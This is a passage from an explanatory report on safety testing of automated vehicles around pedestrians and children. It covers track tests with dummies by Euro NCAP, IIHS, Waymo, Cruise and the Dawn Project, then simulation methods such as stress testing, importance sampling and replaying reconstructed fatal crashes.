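The results also raise doubts about ratings. According to Carrier Management (2025), the CR-V had earned "advanced" in IIHS's earlier night-time evaluation, and the Forester had earned the top grade, "superior". IIHS had not evaluated the CX-5 at night. The standard dummies in that evaluation wear black shirts and blue trousers. A car with a good grade failed most of the time once testers changed the clothes and the light. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequin requirements may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly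 for them, and they recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. The clothing results do not transfer directly to robotaxis with lidar, which supplies its own light and measures shape by distance. But robotaxis also rely on learned detectors, so their developers need to run the same kind of test to find out which clothes impair detection.

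### Waymo's test town

ADS developers publish much less about their track tests than Euro NCAP does. Waymo's best-known site is Castle, a former air force base near Atwater in California. Consumer Reports, which joined a press tour in 2017, described 91 acres with cul-de-sacs, roundabouts, hidden driveways and a railway crossing without trains. Waymo said it had more than 20,000 structured tests there. It later put the site at 113 acres and the number of scenarios at over 40,000, not counting variations. Both figures count situations, so an outsider can't learn from them how often a car drove each one or how often it failed.

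Waymo takes its scenarios from national crash databases, situations its trained drivers have met on public roads, and staff suggestions. It also invents some it has never seen. In one scene, a person walks out of a portable toilet onto the street. In others, rubbish falls off a truck ahead of the car, or a cyclist appears from behind an obstruction. At Castle, Waymo also sends cars through rain tunnels and over potholes, which can reveal problems with the sensors and their mountings that a software simulator might leave out.

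In the scenes that Consumer Reports saw, employees rather than dummies rode bicycles, jaywalked and drove erratically. This exposes the sensors to real human shapes and movements, but the testers cannot let a car come close to hitting a colleague, so the most dangerous scenes need a dummy or a simulator.

In one demonstration, four employees played a careless moving crew and spilled boxes onto the road in front of a Waymo car while another car came the other way. The Waymo car stopped, let the other car pass and drove around the boxes. The crew repeated the scene twice with slightly different timing. Stephanie Villegas, who designed the site, would not say how many repetitions Waymo does in total, but said that her team repeats a test until the car has learned what it needs to. This is a sensible way to develop a car, but the last successful run is weak evidence for safety because the engineers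 have been working towards that result. A fairer test would use scenes that the developers had not seen.

The press demonstration had a similar weakness. Axios' *Inside Waymo's self-driving car testing grounds* describes its reporter's ride in a car with no driver, but on a preset, well-practised course. A Waymo employee in the car said the software would still react to anything unexpected.

After a test run at Castle, Waymo can create hundreds of variations of it in a simulator. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* gives the example of a cyclist who covers 100 metres in two seconds, which nobody could stage with a real bicycle. Waymo also repeats on the track some scenarios that its cars have already passed in simulation, to see whether the simulator was right. More recently, Waymo has adopted an explicit standard for one family of staged conflicts, comparing its software with a model of an attentive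 human driver.

Waymo's description of Castle dates from 2020, and the company has since bought a test site in Arizona. Vanek (2026), in *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*, reports that Waymo paid $220 million for Chrysler's former proving grounds northwest of Phoenix, which give it nearly 5,500 acres in the state. That is almost fifty times the size of Castle, with much more room for tests at motorway speeds. It is unclear from the purchase whether Waymo is winding down its work in California.

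### Cruise's tests with child-sized dummies

In November 2023, the news site The Intercept reported results of dummy tests by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, from internal company documents. In one test drive, Cruise's software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* describes the dummy as toddler-sized.

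A single run with few published details cannot show how often Cruise's cars would have hit a child. The car may have recognised the dummy too late to stop, predicted its path wrongly or planned badly. But a car that recognises a dummy and hits it anyway would pass a test of detection alone, so the run shows why testers need to test the whole vehicle. Cruise's staff also saw a problem with how the cars treated children in general. The documents suggested that the cars might need to tell children from adults to take extra care around children. After simulated tests, the staff could not rule out that a car driving itself would have struck a child.

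In Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023), Erik Moser, Cruise's director of communications, responded that the company's driverless cars had always performed better than a human benchmark and had never hit a child on the road. He put the risk at one potential collision with a child every 300 million miles and said that Cruise had since improved on this. No robotaxi fleet had driven anything like 300 million miles by 2023, so the figure must come from a model or simulation rather than a count of collisions. Moser's statement does not include the assumptions behind it. Futurism reports that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, objected to the comparison with humans. He cited a Cruise memo in which, by his account, the company said its cars could hit more children than an average rideshare driver would.

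By then Cruise was already in trouble over another crash. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California stopped the company's driverless operations, and Cruise recalled its cars. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the remaining work to driver assistance for its own cars.

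### The Dawn Project's tests of Tesla software

Outsiders can also stage such tests. The Dawn Project is a US campaign against software it considers unsafe, mainly Tesla's driving software. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, is also chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells software to car brands, as InsideEVs notes. The campaign had paid for two Super Bowl advertisements by early 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Super Bowl Ad Slams Tesla's Full-Self Driving Mode Used Around School Buses*. O'Dowd therefore has a public position to defend and possibly a commercial interest.

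In February 2025, the Dawn Project (2025) reported that version 13 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drove past stopped school buses and hit a mannequin crossing in front of them. In June, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, the Dawn Project repeated the test there for reporters, on neighbourhood streets rather than a closed track. According to the Austin Chronicle, the test used a rented school bus, and the car's driver entered a route and then kept off the brakes and steering wheel. Streetsblog's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe for U.S. Roads* (2025) reports that as the car accelerated to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the red lights and extended the stop sign, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path.

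The car passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs, according to the Dawn Project's statement about the Austin event. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reported six runs, all failures. After hitting the mannequin, the car paused for a few seconds and then continued along its route.

In August 2022, Tesla had sent O'Dowd a letter demanding that he take down the campaign's earlier mannequin videos, which it said misrepresented its technology. Another objection is that, as sold, the system is not an ADS. Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies* points out that the system's full name is Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and that Tesla requires a fully attentive driver. A driver who deliberately does nothing is using the system against its instructions. This is a fair point about who is responsible for a crash,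 but it doesn't explain why the software drove on. The objection is also weaker for a robotaxi service if the service runs similar software with no one at the wheel.

The timing is a more serious weakness. At 25 mph, a car with a half-second delay needs about 12.5 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 9 m/s². If the volunteer pushed the mannequin out 10 metres ahead, a car that reacted this quickly would still have hit it. Reporters' accounts do not give this distance, and a volunteer cannot repeat it to within a few centimetres as Euro NCAP's platforms do. The accounts also disagree on how much warning the bus gave. Streetsblog says the lights and sign came on once the car was accelerating, while the Chronicle describes a bus with its sign already out. Continuing to drive after the impact is harder to excuse, because the car then had enough time to stop.

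### Few runs and known conditions

Track tests are better at revealing a fault than at showing that a car is safe. If a car hits the dummy in eight runs out of eight, the method behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would fail at least 69% of such runs. If it passes all ten of Euro NCAP's verification runs with the child dummy, the same method rules out only failure rates above 26%. That result assumes the ten runs are a random sample of all the combinations, and it covers only dart-outs with that dummy, in those clothes, on a dry track.

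Repeating the same run many times reduces uncertainty only about that run. If a car stops for the dummy in all 300 runs at 40 km/h, its failure rate in exactly that set-up is probably below 1%. But all 300 runs use the same dummy, jacket and row of parked cars. Testers with a fixed budget usually learn more by varying the dummy's clothes, the lighting and the hiding place between runs.

Manufacturers know Euro NCAP's test conditions years in advance, so they can obtain the same dummies, record them on their own tracks and add the recordings to the training data. Random selection stops them from preparing for ten particular runs, but all the runs come from a published set. A detector can therefore become very good at recognising dummies without improving much on people. This is less of a problem for brakes, which work just as well for a child as for a dummy.

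### Whether a dummy can stand in for a child

Makers design test dummies to look human to several kinds of sensor but, as with simulated images, a network may respond to details that a person ignores, such as the outline of a platform beneath the feet. A dummy can be easier to recognise than a child because it stands upright against a plain background and may have appeared in the network's training data. It can also be harder to recognise, because a network trained to ignore shop-window mannequins and people on posters might give it a low score. The car would then fail a test that it would have passed with a real child. This possibility does not excuse Tesla's software in Austin, since a car should also avoid an unfamiliar object of that size in the road.

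Kidd and Spivey found that strips of reflective tape could stop two cars from responding to the same mannequin, which shows that detection was sensitive to appearance. The differences between a mannequin and a person might therefore matter too. But they compared outfits on one adult mannequin, and did not compare mannequins with people or adults with children, so their results don't show whether the cars would have responded better or worse to real pedestrians.

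Children's smaller size also affects detection. A child 1.15 metres tall covers only about 40% as many pixels in a camera image as a 1.8-metre adult with the same proportions at the same distance. A child 20 metres away appears as small as an adult 31 metres away. A good result with an adult dummy is therefore weak evidence of how the vehicle will respond to a child at the same distance, especially if a bonnet hides the child's lower half.

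Euro NCAP's child dummy also crosses in a straight line at a steady speed, while a real child may stop halfway, turn back for a ball or trip. These changes matter most to the software that predicts the child's path, and a car can brake correctly for the dummy even if it predicts real children's movements poorly. On a school street, other children and a crossing guard might lead an ADS to slow down early. Euro NCAP's standard track has to be clear of them, so an ADS may drive faster there than it would outside a school, though it can also detect the child more easily.

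A developer can check part of this safely by parking a car and recording its sensor data and the detector's confidence scores as volunteers walk past. Children and dummies of the same height would cross at the same distances in the same clothes. If the scores are consistently higher for the dummies, the track tests are too easy. Recordings from a parked car can show whether the detector recognises a child, but not whether the car would have stopped. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reports that Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, was teaching its cars to recognise children even in Halloween costumes and to act more cautiously around them.

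## How simulated scenarios are built and searched for failures

A simulator can run far more versions of a pedestrian dart-out than a track crew can stage, but engineers have to choose which versions to run and decide how the other road users should behave.

### From a sentence to a million runs

Engineers start with a sentence such as "a child crosses from behind a parked car". They list the quantities that could affect the outcome, give each one a range, and pick one value from each range to define a single run. They often call the sentence the functional scenario, the set of ranges the logical scenario, and the chosen values the concrete scenario. The table shows an invented example.

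| Parameter | Range | One run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 10 to 30 mph | 20 mph |
| Distance to the child's path when she comes into view | 5 to 40 m | 15 m |
| Speed of the child | 1 to 4 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Gap between the parked car and the tested car's path | 0.5 to 2 m | 1 m |
| Height of the child | 0.9 to 1.5 m | 1.15 m |
| Friction between tyres and road | 0.3 (snow) to 0.9 (dry) | 0.7 |

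In this run, if the car takes half a second to detect the child and build up brake pressure, it stops after 10.3 metres, well short of her. On snow, it would reach her path 2.1 seconds after she came into view, still moving at about 9 mph. By then she would have run 5 metres and be out of the way, but a child walking at 1 m/s would still be in front of the car. Engineers who changed only the friction, or only the child's speed, would see no collision, so they have to test combinations.

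Testing every combination of six parameters with ten values each takes a million runs. At 10 seconds per run, that would take 116 days on one computer or less than three hours on a thousand. Adding four more such parameters would increase the time on a thousand computers to over three years.

A grid like this shows what could happen, but not how often. To estimate how often, engineers need the probability of each combination of parameter values, and the parameters are not independent. For example, snow probably slows both running children and many cars.

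### Where scenarios come from

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe scenarios written by experts, generated from parameter ranges, or based on driving logs and crash reports. Expert-written scenarios are easy to read and to check against traffic rules, but they cover only situations the experts thought of.

Crash databases record events that have hurt people. A police report usually gives the road layout and the type of collision, but not the speed of each vehicle at every moment, so engineers have to fill in the rest. The databases also describe the mistakes of human drivers, such as looking at a phone, which differ from those an ADS might make, such as braking hard for a plastic bag.

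Driving logs provide many measurements of how road users move. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which is open to outside researchers, draws on 103,354 recorded segments of 20 seconds each. Waymo cut these into overlapping 9.1-second windows, nearly half a million of them for training (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*). Each window contains the positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians ten times a second. Crashes and close calls are rare in these data, so engineers often make an ordinary recording more dangerous, for example by moving a pedestrian closer to the road.

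More recently, researchers have also used large language models to turn a crash report or a one-sentence description into a scenario file that a simulator can run. This is quick, and the model may produce combinations that an expert would not. It may also place a child in the same space as a parked car, or add made-up details that the crash report left out. A program can check the file for overlapping objects before the run, but the made-up details look just like real ones. A language model also gives no reliable estimate of how often the event happens on real roads.

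### Random sampling and danger scores

Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals for searching simulated scenarios: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

Random sampling from a realistic distribution is the most direct way to meet the last goal, but it finds rare failures slowly. If one run in a million ends in a collision, there is a 37% chance that a million random runs will include no collisions.

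Optimisation finds failures faster by using near misses. Testers define a danger score, such as the smallest distance between the car and the child during the run. A genetic algorithm, for example, runs 50 random scenarios, keeps the 10 in which the car came closest, and mixes and slightly alters their parameters to make the next 50. After several rounds, most runs are close calls and some may be collisions. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) presents a method that starts instead from a complete drive without a collision. Software looks for moments when the car came close to another road user, giving the highest rank to pedestrians who cross its path. It then extracts that part of the drive, alters it slightly and runs it again.

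These methods work well when danger builds up gradually. If the car stops 3 metres from the child at 20 mph and 1 metre from her at 23 mph, the score leads the search towards higher speeds. But a learned detector may fail without any gradual change in the score. It might recognise the child in every plain coat, so that the car always stops well short of her, and miss her completely in a striped one. The scores for the plain coats would then give the optimiser no reason to try stripes.

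### Adaptive stress testing

The six parameters in the table stay fixed during a run, so they cannot describe a child who turns back halfway across the road. Adaptive stress testing can produce this behavior because a program controls the pedestrian from moment to moment and learns which movements lead to a collision. Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

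In this reinforcement learning setup, the learner is the program that runs the test, and the car's software stays the same. The state is each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. At each time step, the action consists of six numbers per pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The program can therefore cause a crash through the pedestrian's movements, bad sensor readings, or both. Over 100 time steps, one pedestrian requires 600 numbers, far too many for a grid search.

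The reward depends on what happens at each step:

- if there is a collision: 0
- if time runs out without a collision: −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian)
- at any other step: −ln(1 + M)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the action is compared with a model of ordinary behaviour. If one of the six numbers is three standard deviations from its expected value and the other five match theirs, M is 3 and the penalty for that step is 1.39. There is no penalty for a step in which the pedestrian walks straight ahead and the sensor readings are perfect. The large penalty pushes the program to find a collision, and its distance term rewards early attempts that come close. The small penalties then push the program towards the collision that needs the least unusual behaviour.

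The tested car used a simple handwritten driving rule with no learned component, drove at 25 mph, and reacted only to pedestrians already in the road. Koren and colleagues compared two search methods: a tree search, which tries out and extends sequences of actions, and a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of simulator steps each search needed and the total reward of the neural network's best collision. Starting distances are measured from the middle of the nearer lane.

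| Pedestrians | Steps, tree search | Steps, neural network | Reward, neural network | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −1.7 | Car |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

The reward of −1.7 points to a real fault in the car. It hits a pedestrian who simply walks into the road, because it does not respond to her until she steps off the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car monitor the area beyond the kerb. Their claim that the neural network needed less than 1% of the tree search's steps is correct for two of the three cases, but in the 4-metre case it needed 43%.

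### Impossible and unavoidable crashes

A common objection is that a program that controls the pedestrian will find crashes no car could avoid, for example by making her walk into the side of a passing car or accelerate faster than any human can. Koren and colleagues themselves blame the pedestrian in two of the three cases above, and say that such crashes give the car's designer no insight.

Hard limits on speed and acceleration rule out impossible movements, and small penalties for unusual actions steer the search toward likely crashes. But the estimate of what is likely comes from the pedestrian model, which was crude in this experiment. On average, its pedestrians hold their course whether or not a car is coming, whereas most real people stop when they see one. The paper leaves a more realistic model to future work.

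Testers can also build avoidability into the search. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper reactions. For a car approaching something that is not moving along the road, the safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

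Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum possible acceleration during that time, and b the minimum braking it must then apply. If the lengthwise distance falls below d and the sideways distance falls below a similar limit, the car must respond properly, for example by braking at least as hard as b. Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

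Corso and colleagues then trained the search with the old and the new reward and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the old reward, but it had responded improperly in all of those found with the new one, in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all when a pedestrian walked out in front of it. With the old reward, the search also kept finding the same failure. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the first car usually stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The team therefore also tried a bonus for collisions whose paths differ from those already found.

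These formulas depend on settings that somebody has to choose. Corso and colleagues set the response time, ρ, to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. At 25 mph, with their values for a and b, the safe distance is 9.1 metres, but a response time of half a second would increase it to 15.6 metres. The rules they used also cover only how a car responds once the situation is dangerous. A car that passes parked SUVs outside a school at 40 mph, brakes correctly when a child appears and still hits her would not be at fault, even though it could have avoided her by driving more slowly.

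### Importance sampling

A list of likely, avoidable crashes still does not give a crash rate. To estimate one with fewer runs, testers can make dangerous situations more common in the simulation than on real roads and then correct for it. This is importance sampling. The estimate is:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

In this formula, n is the number of runs, and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the scenario's probability in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. Each crash is weighted by p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), so it counts for less the more the testers have raised its probability. This makes the estimate right on average, because the weight cancels out the scenario appearing q/p times as often in the test as in ordinary traffic.

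Suppose that a child runs out at the last moment in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and that the car hits her in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.0002. In 10,000 ordinary runs, a tester would expect two crashes and could easily see none or four. If the tester instead makes the child run out at the last moment in half of all runs, 1,000 runs will include about 500 dart-outs and about 100 crashes. The tester weights each crash by the true dart-out rate divided by the simulated rate, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, give or take about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need around 555,000 runs to be as precise.

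The estimate is sensitive to the assumed frequencies. If last-moment dart-outs really happen in 1 encounter in 500, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the error. The estimate can also be unstable when the tester is wrong about which situations are dangerous. An ordinary encounter has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so a crash in one of the 500 ordinary runs raises the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0022. If such crashes are possible but none occurs during the test, the estimate is too low but looks precise.

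### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A tester can choose q by hand in a two-parameter example, but this is much harder in real traffic, where dozens of cars make decisions several times a second. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues found that adding a few well-timed dangerous moves to otherwise normal traffic is enough to reduce the number of test miles without biasing the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when those moves happen.

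The simulation uses a model of normal traffic built from large sets of recorded driving in Michigan. Ten times a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical nearby car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other cars drive normally. The reward penalises variance in the importance-sampling estimate, so the network learns to cause the crashes that make the estimate precise.

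Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a similar task because few moments in normal traffic affect whether a crash happens, and those moments got lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no other car's move could have much effect, which made up 99.78% of the training steps on a two-lane highway. They also found that a network trained only on traffic it controlled underestimated the crash rate, because it never learned that a dangerous move could cause a crash if it never made that move. To prevent this, they collected the training data with a fixed rule that made the critical car misbehave 1% of the time.

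Each simulated test was a 400-metre drive. The ADS crashed about once in 6 million tests in normal traffic and once in about 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in normal traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also ran over 200 million tests in normal traffic, which let them confirm that the two estimates agreed. The reduction in tests was similar at a simulated German roundabout.

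Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on a 4-kilometre highway loop and an urban track in Michigan. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 on the urban track. Feng and colleagues estimate that the same precision would take 25 million and 21 million tests in normal traffic. They therefore claim that their method is around 100,000 times faster, though nobody could drive the millions of tests needed to check this.

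Feng and colleagues achieved this larger speed-up with a simplified traffic model, because the detailed one would have required around 10,000 loops of the track, too many for a university group. The crash rates therefore describe the car in simplified traffic. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the experiment tested its planning, steering and brakes but not its perception. All the other road users were vehicles. Feng and colleagues say that the method could include other conditions, such as weather, if researchers collected enough data on how often they occur. Such data would be hard to get for children running into the road.

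### How other road users behave

Any simulated test needs people and vehicles around the tested car, and the simplest way to get them is to replay a recording. Replayed road users cannot react, so this works only while the tested car drives as the recorded car did. Montali and colleagues point out that once the tested car departs from the recording, the replayed drivers seem far too aggressive because they never give way, and some of the resulting collisions are false alarms.

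Rule-based road users react to the tested car, but often too well to expose its mistakes. Under the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula, each car adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A tested car that cuts in dangerously may avoid a crash because the simulated driver behind always brakes in time. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard drivers in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, because its developers had designed them never to crash.

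Learned road users are trained to imitate recorded people. They can react without being perfectly polite, but their training data contains few dangerous moments, because these are rare in recordings. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes learned drivers that matched normal traffic closely but crashed unrealistically often. The researchers added a step that checks for conflicts and lets a dangerous move through only with a certain probability, which they set so that the simulated crash rate matches the real one. Matching the rate does not ensure that each crash unfolds realistically.

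Another approach trains simulated road users by self-play, in which they learn by driving among copies of themselves. They can become skilled at avoiding collisions without behaving like people, so researchers need to measure realism separately from skill.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo's public competition is the best-known measure of such realism. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. They work with positions on a map, not camera or lidar data. The simulated road users must react to events ten times a second instead of following a preset path.

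The score estimates how probable the recorded real outcome is, based on the 32 simulated ones. In simplified form, if the real cyclist rode at 5 m/s and the simulated cyclist falls in the same narrow speed band in 8 of the 32 simulations, the likelihood is 8/32, or 0.25. If the simulated cyclist rides at 7 m/s in all 32, the likelihood is close to zero. The score rewards variety among the simulations because nobody can know which of several reasonable things a person will do.

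The original version had nine such measures. Four cover speed, turning and acceleration; three cover distance to other objects, collisions and time to collision; and two cover distance to the road edge and leaving the road. The total is a weighted average between 0 and 1, in which collisions and leaving the road count double. In 2023, road users who kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. A copy of the real recording scored only 0.722, because the scoring compares behaviour over the whole eight seconds and does not require events to happen at exactly the same moment. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as the practical maximum.

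Later scores are higher, but they are not comparable with those from 2023 because Waymo has changed the measures. The results tracker Wizwand, in *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, lists a best score of 0.786 on the 2025 version, for a model called SMART-R1. All 14 listed scores lie between 0.770 and 0.786, which suggests that progress has slowed. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit results.

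A high score does not make a simulator good for safety testing. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO a score of 0.653 on the 2024 measures, even though its drivers follow simple rules. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained by self-play alone scored 0.68, and a version regularised with some human data scored 0.725. A model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 but had more collisions than the self-play drivers. Some entrants in 2023 discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this removes the distracted drivers found in real traffic and can hide collisions that the tested car caused.

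Entrants in Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge have to simulate pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. But the main score combines all three, so a model that simulates vehicles well can rank highly even if it simulates pedestrians poorly. The rules now apply the measures for time to collision and running red lights to vehicles only. They also leave out anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts, so a child hidden behind an SUV at that moment is never part of the test. Montali and colleagues wrote in 2023 that planners need to be cautious near places where someone may emerge, and they planned to add such people in a later round, but the current rules still exclude them.

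Researchers are also building separate pedestrian models. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) presents simulated pedestrians that learn to cross a road with limits on what they perceive, how often they make decisions and how they move. They reproduce ten patterns seen in real people, including when they start to cross and how they adjust on the way. They also have fewer collisions than the standard pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Fewer collisions alone don't show that the model is realistic, because pedestrians who never left the pavement would also avoid them. The ten patterns are better evidence, but they describe people crossing roads and may not apply to a child chasing a ball into the road.

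### When a search finds no failure

What testers can conclude from a search that finds no failures depends on how the search chose its runs. If they draw the runs at random from a realistic distribution, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the simulated collision rate. The rule does not apply to an optimiser's runs, because the optimiser chooses each one based on earlier ones. An optimiser's result may still be more reassuring, since the optimiser concentrates its runs on situations that its score rates as dangerous. But the result gives little evidence about faults that the score does not guide the optimiser towards, such as the one involving the striped coat.

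Failures can also be confined to a very small share of the parameter combinations. Suppose the car fails only when each of the six parameters lies in one particular tenth of its range. This region contains a millionth of all combinations, and a million uniformly random runs have a 63% chance of hitting it. If the dangerous part of each range is half as wide, the region is 64 times smaller and the chance is less than 2%. If the fault depends on something that is not a parameter, such as the pattern on the child's coat, no number of runs will find it. Some simulators also give different results when the same run is repeated, so a car that has passed a scenario may fail it on a repeat.

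Testers can check how well a search works by planting a fault in the driving software. For example, they might delay the brakes by 0.3 seconds whenever a child in the scenario is under a metre tall and the road is wet. If the search misses this fault, they have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in the unaltered software. Mathematical verification could in principle prove that a model of the system has no failures, but Feng and colleagues note that such methods still face major challenges with AI systems.

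## Replaying conflicts against a model of a human driver

A search can produce thousands of simulated collisions, and engineers then have to decide which ones a good driver would have avoided. One way is to replay each conflict with a reference driver model, a computer model of an attentive human driver. A conflict here is a situation in which someone has to brake hard or swerve to prevent a collision.

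Engineers first reconstruct the conflict from police records, sensor recordings or a track test. They need to know where each road user was, how fast each one moved and what blocked the view. They then replace one driver with the driving software. The simulation runs in closed loop, so the software can slow down, swerve or carry on. They run the same conflict again with the reference driver model in that role, and compare whether there was a collision and at what speed. Much of the published work on this method comes from Waymo, which also built the driver models it uses.

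### The fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's first large study compared the company's software with the people who had actually crashed, not with a model of a human driver. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) looked at all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the vehicles' own data recorders. The firm did not know that the work was for Waymo or what its purpose was.

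In each crash, Scanlon and colleagues identified an initiator, who made the first surprising move, and usually a responder, who had to react to it. If a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, that driver is the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder. Waymo's software replaced one driver at a time, and only drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. That left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders to replace.

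Replacing a driver creates a timing problem. Suppose a speeding driver covered the last 200 metres to a junction at 20 metres per second and hit a car that had run a stop sign. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so it would drive at 16 metres per second and arrive 2.5 seconds later, after the other car had gone. The simulation would then record a crash avoided only by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore moved the starting point (here to 160 metres from the junction) so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. The other road user never braked or swerved in the simulation, even if the real one had. The team ran every case five times and kept the worst result, though the repeats hardly differed.

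The table shows how many collisions the simulated Waymo car avoided.

| Type of crash | Waymo as initiator | Waymo as responder |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | None |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 |

The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of safe driving, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough of a gap, and an ADS that follows traffic rules is designed not to do these things. The human crashes also include none of the mistakes that only an ADS would make, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

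The responder results are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided collisions, the Waymo car needed no hard braking or swerving, usually because it had slowed down early. In the three front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and the Waymo car could do little to avoid it. In the remaining four crashes, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the Waymo car braked but still hit it. The smallest reduction in impact speed in these four was from 43 mph to 35, and the largest was from 39 to 13.

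Pedestrian crashes matter especially in this area because Maricopa County, which includes Chandler, regularly ranks among the US counties with the highest pedestrian death rates (Waymo, 2021). In nine of the ten pedestrian cases with Waymo as responder, the person was crossing without right of way, and in the tenth a jogger was in the traffic lane. But the reconstructions mostly left out uninvolved traffic, so if a parked van had hidden the pedestrian from the original driver, the simulated Waymo car may have had a clear view. Its success in all ten cases is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a child who runs out from behind an SUV.

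Scanlon and colleagues simulated the sensors, modelling their range, field of view and delays, and the time the system takes to identify an object confidently. They set the simulated sensors to average performance, so the study did not include an unusually noisy lidar return or a detector that misses someone for half a second. They also do not make clear how much of the learned perception software they ran on simulated raw data and how much they replaced with a simpler model of its usual output. Either way, the study is much better evidence about planning than about detection.

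### Waymo's attentive-driver model

Many of the drivers in Chandler were impaired, according to police, and others may have been distracted. Outperforming them is a low standard for a robotaxi, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, added a reference model of a driver who is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. They called it NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

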